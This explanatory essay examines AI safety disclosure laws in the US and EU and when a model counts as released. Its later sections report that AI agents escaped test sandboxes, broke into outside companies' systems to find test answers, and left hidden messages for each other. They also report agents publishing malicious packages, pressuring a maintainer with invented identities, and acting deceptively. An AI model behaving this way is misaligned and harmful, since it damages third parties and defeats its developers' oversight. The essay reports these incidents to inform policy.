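# Safety disclosure duties for AI models before public release

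## How a frontier model reaches release and which laws require disclosure

A safety disclosure duty legally requires the developer of an AI model to tell a government or the public what it knows about the model's dangers. The first such duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. The American laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Performing that many operations would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Only a few companies build models at this scale, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

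Most of the disclosure duties fall due at release, when the developer lets people outside the company use the model.

### From training run to general release

Development starts with a training run, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. At this stage the developer knows how much computing power it is using and can estimate from smaller models how well the new one will predict text. It knows far less about particular abilities. No formula can predict from computing power whether the model could help somebody culture a pathogen. The law can already apply during training. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* quotes the definition that both statutes share, under which a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model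 or begun training one.

During the training run, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, so that it can restart after a fault and track progress. Staff can test a checkpoint for dangerous abilities, but a low score is weak evidence of safety. At this stage the model continues text but follows instructions poorly, and it may fail at tasks it could do after a little more training.

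That further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, use software tools and work through long problems. It can change the model's abilities enough to make test results from an earlier checkpoint out of date. The 10^26 threshold includes the computing power used for these later modifications as well as the original run. Developers may also keep a version with few or no refusals, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

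Testers run safety tests during this work and after it. They ask the model for help with weapons, set it to attack simulated computer networks, and look for signs that it deceives the people who oversee it. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. In the United States, government testing is based on agreements with developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine governance schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release. These tests provide the best evidence available before release, but they show only what testers got the model to do in the time they had, which may fall well short of what it can do.

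A company can start using a model internally before the tests end. Employees have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The model may have access to the company's software, computers and the model's own weights, and the filters meant for the public may be off. The risks are theft, sabotage and loss of control, and they fall on people who are not customers. The Code of Practice treats a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat, alongside disloyal employees. The developer also learns things from internal use that tests miss, because the model is given tasks that nobody designed as a test, but outsiders see very little of this.

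Some models then go only to selected outside organisations. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, but the June executive order made the arrangement voluntary. Limited access lets outside experts find and report faults, though it also means more people could leak or misuse the model.

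Evidence about a model and the opportunity for harm both grow fastest with general release, because many people use the model in many different ways. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), records that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed outside databases without authorisation. These risks were hypothetical a year earlier.

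In practice, developers don't always follow this sequence. A developer may resume training after a bad test result, use one version internally while testing another, or never release the model.

### System cards, frameworks and incident reports

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes what the model can do, how it performed in safety tests and what safeguards surround it. Companies published system cards before any law required them. The state laws now require a transparency report at or before release and allow a system card to serve as one. In the report, every frontier developer must list the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, supported languages and output types, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The EU counterpart is the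 model report, a longer, confidential document that developers send to the European AI Office before the model reaches the EU market.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and it concerns the company more than any single model. It covers which capabilities would count as dangerous, what the company does when a model reaches them, and how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. Once a large developer has published its framework, the state laws require the developer to follow it, but they leave most of the content to the company. As Gluck observes, neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test.

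Both documents turn on the term "catastrophic risk", which California and New York define identically. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of conduct by the model:

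- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human intervention
- escape from the control of the developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would not meet the definition. But "development, storage, use or deployment" covers a model from the start of its development, so a risk can legally count as catastrophic before anyone outside the company has used the model. The EU regime uses the broader notion of systemic risk, which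 includes harmful manipulation and, according to CSIS, disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

Developers file incident reports with the authorities after something has gone wrong. California's "critical safety incidents" are unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and deception by a model to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater risk. Only the last requires no actual harm to people or property, and it is also the one a developer is most likely to encounter before release. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours under the New York and Illinois laws, or 24 hours in all three states if lives are in imminent danger. Deadlines under the EU's Code range from two days, for serious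 disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

### Duties to users and duties of care

A user-facing duty, such as the duty to put a leaflet in a box of pills, is owed to the person who uses the product and helps that person decide whether and how to use it. A report about catastrophic risk mainly serves people who may never use the model and so can't protect themselves by using it differently, such as the victims of an attack that it helped to plan. The state transparency report serves both groups, since it lists the model's languages and intended uses for customers and also includes risk assessments that matter to everybody.

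A duty to disclose also differs from a duty of care, which requires taking reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help to attackers, publishes the finding accurately and releases the model unchanged. It has met a duty to disclose but may well have breached a duty of care. A careful company that publishes nothing may have met its duty of care while breaching a duty to disclose. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, describes a proposed statutory duty of care that would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users in the design, development and operation of AI platforms. This duty would cover development as well as the finished product, but it would protect only users.

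California's legislators knew they were choosing the lighter form of regulation. In 2024, Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required, among other things, that developers be able to shut a model down completely. In the findings of the law that followed, *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators declared an intent to create more transparency and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". John Bailey defends the choice in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and her Carnegie coauthors see it as a response to a dilemma about evidence. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may be too late, so the law first makes companies produce the evidence. Both are good arguments for starting with disclosure,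 but they are not reasons to require the evidence only at release.

### The laws in December 2026

Illinois joined California and New York on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which takes effect in two stages, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. In the EU, the AI Act binds every company that puts a covered model on the market, and the Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance by other means. The federal entry is a bill, described here using the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

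| Law | Who is covered | Main disclosures | Date of effect | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public framework; transparency report at release; incident reports; confidential summaries on internal use | 1 January 2026 | In force |
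| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities | As in California, with faster incident reports and a filing on ownership and contacts | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As in California, with faster incident reports, a state filing and published results of yearly audits | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
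| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations on the EU market; the AI Office can exempt models or add smaller ones | Framework and model report to the AI Office; serious-incident reports; public summaries where necessary | 2 August 2025 | In force; AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10^26 operations; higher tiers start at $50 million revenue with $1 billion AI spending, and at $5 billion with $10 billion | Public framework; transparency report at release; incident reports; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use | None | Bill in House committee; revision under way |

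The federal tiers would define large developers differently. A young company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending falls below the states' large-developer threshold but would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. The bill also goes beyond disclosure for the very largest developers, since outside verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

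No federal statute yet overrides the state laws, despite several attempts. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and an agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested each federal move on these grounds, and the dispute was unresolved at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

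Congress could settle the matter, and two drafts would do so in different ways. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, was released on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have suspended for three years every state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, so states would have lost their say over the period before release. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes, so the word "new" may not protect laws already on the books. Generally applicable laws would survive, probably including negligence law and its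 duty of care.

The bill is not close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the terms in the table may change.

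Whichever government ends up in charge, all the American texts require the fullest public account of a model's risks when the model is released. Frameworks must cover internal use in general terms, and California receives confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months. But a company that uses a frontier model only internally may never have to publish a transparency report on it, and it is unclear what the company must disclose about that model, and to whom.

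## What counts as releasing a model

The fullest disclosure duties begin at release, so the definition of release determines when those duties apply. Under American laws, a developer has released a model once an outsider has it for use. Under EU law, which grew out of rules on the safety of ordinary products, the test is whether the developer has put the model on the European market. A chatbot that anybody can open in a browser meets both tests, but the tests can lead to different results for what developers do before a public launch and for models that are never launched publicly.

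### The American definitions

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party to use, alter, copy or build into other software. The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exclusion, which come from an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies both and adds only a link to interstate or foreign commerce.

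Under this definition, a developer that gives its model to even one customer, free of charge and in secret, has deployed it and must publish a transparency report. Internal use is not deployment, however many employees use the model. The California text confirms this by requiring a developer's framework to cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", which would be redundant if internal use counted as deployment. The text does not define "extensively".

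The exclusion for development and evaluation is harder to apply. It depends on a "primary purpose", and none of the three texts settles whether that means the developer's purpose or the recipient's. They also don't define "third party". SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a company under common control, but uses the term to add up a group's revenue. A corporate group could run a model across several subsidiaries and argue that the model never reached a third party.

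New York also has a duty that does not depend on deployment. Its law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts before developing a frontier model there. The state learns from the filing which companies to watch, but nothing about any particular model.

A developer must also issue a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. California and New York leave each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The FRONTIER Act would define a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new risk assessment, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature. Retraining a model that nobody outside the developer has used yet would not fit that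 definition, even if it made the model far more dangerous.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses a different test, which is whether an AI system has left the developer's custody. The test makes sense only if giving outsiders access also counts, because the weights of most commercial models stay on the developer's servers while customers use the models over the internet. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out a mismatch in the bill. It directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which are most likely where a model works inside the company with wide permissions and few safeguards, but its penalties apply only when the developer releases the system externally. Officials could demand code, data and weights, but they would first need to know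 which company to ask.

### The European dispute over internal use

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The weights of a language model are a model, and the chat assistant built on them is a system.

The distinction matters because the Act has two trigger terms and applies only one of them to models:

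- **Placing on the market** means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for its first use, either to somebody else or "for own use in the Union".

Article 2(1)(a), which sets the scope of the Act, covers companies that put *systems* into service but does not mention putting *models* into service. The duties on frontier models, including the model report, apply to companies that place a model on the market. On a plain reading, a developer that only uses its model in-house may have put a system into service, but it has not placed a model on the market, so it does not have to produce a model report.

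Pistillo (2025) argues in detail against that reading in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, but calls the question open.

1. A developer that lets staff in a European office work with an in-house AI tool is supplying a system "for own use in the Union" under Article 3(11). Nothing in the Act's definition of a system limits it to systems with outside users.
2. Weights alone are of little use to those staff. To write code or run experiments, a model needs an interface, software tools and permission to reach the company's files and computers. Once the developer adds these, the model is part of a system.
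3. Recital 97 covers a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties on models therefore apply from the time the developer puts the in-house system into service.

If internal use counts as release, disclosure duties could apply much earlier. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that companies' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones. For a model that a company only ever uses internally, the duties would apply only if internal use counts as release.

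Pistillo also argues more directly that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include a company's supply to itself. The Commission's handbook on product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation expressly includes use in a trader's own business. But as Pistillo concedes, this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between the Act's two terms, so the argument from Recital 97 is better.

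The argument still has a weak point at step 3. Courts use recitals, which make up the explanatory preamble to an EU law, to interpret the law's articles but not to override them. Pistillo relies on this rule elsewhere to argue that Recital 109 can't widen a research exemption beyond the words of Article 2(6). A developer could similarly argue that Recital 97 can't add putting models into service when the article leaves it out. The best reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means for a model inside a system, as recitals are meant to do. That seems right, but a court could decide either way.

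Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Some internal use therefore does not trigger the duties. The exception also suggests that other internal use does, because the drafters probably would not have written it if the Act covered no internal use.

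#### The research exclusions

Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before its placement on the market. A developer whose unreleased model writes training code for the next one could argue that this is research and development, so the Act's duties on general-purpose models don't apply. Pistillo answers that the exclusion ends at market placement, which happens once the developer uses the model inside a system. That answer works only if the argument from Recital 97 succeeds. A safer reply is that another sentence of the same recital limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not be excluded.

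Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "regarding" a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done on a model but not work done by it, so the exclusion ends when employees start relying on the model. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic has written that late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 it deployed several snapshots for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with more and more staff using them. It would be hard to say exactly when this stopped being testing.

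Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Most frontier models would not qualify because they have many purposes. A model built only to automate AI research is harder to classify. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. To find the boundary, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a model to have a hidden flaw in order to study the flaw would be scientific research, and finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented research.

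The analogy has limits. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and that the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. If a court adopted that broader meaning, a company might be able to keep a model built purely for AI research entirely outside the Act.

Article 3(11) also requires use "in the Union", so it would not cover an internal model that a developer restricted to its American offices. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the model's output, such as research results, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. That provision mentions systems, not models, so the argument would again need Recital 97 to cover the model.

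#### What the Commission has said

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines list nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight are ordinary kinds of release, such as a download or a chatbot on a website. The ninth is a model that a company uses for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or for processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. With this example, the Commission turned the exception in Recital 97 into a positive test. The guidelines also repeat the rule about a developer that builds its own model into its own system. Pistillo cites the ninth example to support a broad reading, but quotes only the words about internal processes, without the condition attached to them.

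The dispute is therefore about what counts as "essential". The condition is easy to meet if an unreleased model answers a company's customers or checks its product for faults. It is less clear whether using a model for coding or research meets it. A developer can say that it sold models before it had this one and could do so again. But Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Such a company would struggle to argue that its products don't depend on the models its programmers use, though it might still argue that they don't depend on the newest one.

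The guidelines apply even before release if the developer goes on to sell the model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run and expects developers to keep assessing risks from then on. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. But Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the Commission's examples of market placement all concern the EU market. The AI Office said separately that it would clarify how the duties apply during development.

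According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. Developers therefore have good reason to take the ninth example seriously. For now, EU law appears to cover some internal use, but it is uncertain whether it covers the most important one, building the next model.

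### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to seven situations. Many of the answers are readings of untested law.

| Situation | California, New York and FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees use a model to write code | Not a release | Not a release | Disputed; depends on whether the work is "essential" to a product or service |
| Outside testers examine an unreleased model | Not a release if evaluation is the main purpose | Unclear | Probably not a release |
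| Only approved organisations have access | A release if they mainly use the model and don't just evaluate it | A release | Probably a release once an organisation in the EU uses it |
| An unnamed model appears on a public comparison site | Unclear | Probably a release | Probably a release if people in the EU can use it |
| A fraction of existing customers get a new model | A release | A release | A release if any of them are in the EU |
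| A thief takes the weights | Not a release | Probably not a release | Not a release by the developer |
| The developer shelves a finished model | Not a release | Not a release | Not a release unless earlier internal use counts |

The American exclusion for outside testers is sensible because, without it, a developer would owe a public report on its risk assessments before the testers had finished helping with them. But testers can become users. A security company might start by measuring how well a model finds software flaws and then keep using it on its clients' software. At some point its main purpose has changed, but the statutes contain no time limit and no duty to check whether this has happened.

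The exclusion is even harder to apply to public comparison sites, where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers can use these sites to try out a model before announcing it. If the third party is the site's operator, or if the developer's purpose decides the matter, the access is for evaluation and the developer owes no report. If the third parties are the visitors, the exclusion fits less well, because many of them only want an answer. A developer could still plausibly claim the exclusion while thousands of strangers were using the model. That claim would be harder to make in the EU, where the Commission's examples include a chatbot offered for the first time through a website and where free supply counts.

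Trials on existing customers are simpler to classify. A company may send 1% of its customers' questions to a new model to see whether customers like the answers. The company is evaluating the model, but the customers are using a product, and the American definition has no minimum number of users. The developer would do better to argue that the model is a modified version of the old one rather than a new model, and that the changes are not substantial under its own framework. It could postpone the question in the EU by running the trial on customers outside the EU.

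#### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are the main real test of limited access. Organisations received Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. SB 53's exclusion for evaluation covers evaluating the model itself. Anthropic could have claimed it based on Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), which describes the programme as a way for key organisations to test the model before a wider release. But an organisation that uses Mythos to look for security flaws in its own software is evaluating the software, so that access would probably count as deployment under SB 53. The distinction made little practical difference, because Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview anyway. The card was public by 1 June, when Pistillo consulted it.

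In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that three days later the US government ordered both Fable 5 and Mythos offline worldwide, citing a claimed way around the safeguards. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their access to the preview despite the order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing the newer Mythos 5 by 10 September.

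Before ENISA had access to Mythos, it was doubtful whether EU law applied to the model. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* calls it unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody in the EU can use but that somebody elsewhere uses to attack European computers. The law firm adds that Anthropic could probably have relied on the exclusion for research and testing before market placement. ENISA's access leaves the question open, because ENISA was itself testing the model. A developer that gives a model only to American partners may still have duties under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a partner builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market, and the duties fall on the original developer unless it has clearly ruled out European distribution.

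The American answer is clearer for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos, which has weaker safeguards. Fable's general release alone made a transparency report due that day. The statutes leave open whether a report on Fable is also enough for Mythos. The answer depends on whether Mythos counts as a "substantially modified" version, which Anthropic's own framework largely determines in California.

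#### Stolen weights and shelved models

A developer whose weights are stolen has not made them available to anyone, so the theft is not a deployment. If the thief posts them online, thousands of people could be running the model, and the developer would still not have to publish a transparency report on it. The incident rules only partly fill this gap, because the California and New York laws count a theft as an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. The FRONTIER Act would make the theft itself reportable. The EU tries to prevent theft by requiring developers of the most capable models to protect the weights and the computers that hold them.

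Shelved models fall outside the American definition too, even when the developer has found something that the public would want to know. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The public learned this from a newspaper and a company official. No American law required OpenAI to publish a transparency report on the model, and none would have stopped its staff from continuing to use it, which would have given OpenAI an advantage that its rivals could not see.

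OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The report due at that point under California law covers GPT-6.2 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. EU law could treat the two as one model, because the Commission regards everything a developer builds from one large training run as a single model. If both versions came from the same run, OpenAI's duty to assess the risks of GPT-6.2 Astra throughout its life would include the period when GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests.

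## Can a duty to users apply before there are users?

American law requires no transparency report on a model that the developer keeps to itself. For duties owed to users, there is a respectable argument that this is the right result:

1. Duties to users exist so that people exposed to a product can decide whether to use it or take precautions.
2. An unreleased model exposes no user.
3. A duty to inform does nothing when there is nobody to inform.

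If a duty to users requires existing users, it cannot apply before release, and extending it to unreleased models would create paperwork without protecting anyone. Legislators seem to have assumed something similar. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in current AI laws to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from external use, and that obligations start when a product enters the market.

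A sceptic can accept that unreleased models may be harmful and still argue that a duty to inform works only through the decisions of whoever receives the information. A customer who learns that a model invents legal citations can check the citations, but before release no customer has that decision to make. Employees can rely on their employer's training and on workplace law. Outsiders might get hurt, but nobody can say in advance which ones, and they could do little with a warning about a model they have no dealings with. A duty to tell a regulator may be a good idea, but it is a different duty and needs its own justification. An early warning may also become false if the model changes before release, and an accurate account of a dangerous ability can help attackers.

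Much of this argument is right, but its conclusion follows only if the exposed people in the first premise are the users in the second. In several incidents during 2026, the people exposed were not users.

### Who an unreleased model can reach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and searched them for the test answers. They also gained a foothold in someone else's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1.

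OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Scientific American reports that Meta disclosed a similar error, in which one of its models exploited a vulnerability at another company.

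The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately switched on internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

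Not all of these models were unreleased at the time.

| Test | Model | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Internal Model 1 | Unreleased and never meant for release |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least in limited preview |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unreleased |
| Anthropic, April 2026 or later | Opus 4.7 | Probably unreleased |
| Anthropic, April 2026 or later | Mythos 5 | Probably unreleased |
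| Anthropic, April 2026 or later | Internal research model | Unreleased |
| AISI, 25–28 July 2026 | Mythos 5 | Limited access |
| AISI, 25–28 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least in limited preview |

In its running account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) first called the main model responsible a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was an internal prototype with no planned release. GPT‑5.6 Sol entered limited preview on 26 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Anthropic's research model was also not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The two "probably" entries are for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said all its incidents happened in tests it regularly runs before release, so these two models were likely, but not certainly,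 unreleased at the time.

AISI's test is therefore weaker evidence about unreleased models than it first appears. Nolan (2026) reported at the time, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that vetted partners had received Mythos 5 on 9 June. Nobody could buy the set-up that AISI tested, which had the developers' cyber filters off.

That still leaves three models that were certainly unreleased and broke into real organisations' systems. These cases don't refute the second premise if "user" means a customer, but the argument needs "user" to mean anybody exposed to the model, and in that sense the premise is false.

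It is unclear how much these incidents prove. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its incidents and AISI's all took place in tests that told a model to attack something, with the usual filters off, so they reveal little about the risk from an unreleased model that helps the finance department with spreadsheets. OpenAI's case is harder to dismiss because its agents first reached the internet without permission in late May, during training, weeks before the test that led them to Hugging Face.

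#### Employees and testers

A developer's own staff use a model before its release, and some of them may not have safety information that a colleague has. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or how much it mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt it, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. A warning in June would have reached someone who could act on it.

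Outside testers need warnings too, because they decide how tightly to contain a model. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and knew by the next day that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The unsanctioned actions at AISI, nearly all of them by Mythos 5, began on 25 July. Anthropic notified its own testing partner on 27 July and the public on 30 July. A duty to alert everyone testing a model would have covered AISI during those days. A warning might have changed nothing, since OpenAI's disclosure was already public and AISI had still left internet access on. But AISI lists among the causes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough, and news about the model it was testing would have been a good reason to do so.

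### People who cannot choose

The first premise fits the leaflet in a box of pills, but it leaves out people who benefit because somebody else read the disclosure.

The July incidents are an example. OpenAI published an embarrassing report on 21 July. Its competitor Anthropic read the report, began its own search two days later, and a day after that had found three break-ins, so it could contact the organisations concerned. The two it reached had never chosen to deal with the model that attacked them, and they had not noticed the attack. They learned of it because OpenAI had published its report. OpenAI's agents had escaped through a software flaw, which OpenAI also reported to the software's maker. A fix for such a flaw protects everyone who runs the software, including people who have never heard of the incident.

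Environmental law already relies on this mechanism. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. People who live near a factory can't choose what air they breathe, but they can complain to the council or find a lawyer, and the factory's managers know they can.

A sceptic can correctly object that none of this is disclosure *to users*, and that none of the user-facing laws required OpenAI and Anthropic to publish. These objections concern who should receive the information, and leave open whether the developer should have to disclose it to anyone.

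The incidents also suggest a duty to tell the people a model has already affected, who can be owed this even if the model is never released. The sceptic is right that there is nobody to warn before an incident, because nobody can yet name those people. Afterwards the developer often can. In Anthropic's case, the organisations affected in April heard nothing for at least twelve weeks, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Existing law does little about such delays. American data-breach laws generally require the business that holds the data to notify people, and in these incidents that business was the victim. California's incident reports go to the state rather than to the people affected.

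### Preparing to warn

A duty to inform users can apply before there are any, because the developer has to test the model, keep the records and correct the draft warning as results come in. The third premise, that a duty to inform does nothing without an audience, leaves out this work. A developer can't wait until the morning of release to find out what its model does under pressure, and by then it has made most of the decisions that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic says a model is tested before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

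Anthropic's audits before the release of Mythos 5 did not reveal how recklessly the model could behave when a task seemed impossible. After the incidents, the company rebuilt one of the scenarios in a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. A security team deciding how much freedom to give Mythos 5 would want to know these results, but they were not available in June because nobody had run the test yet.
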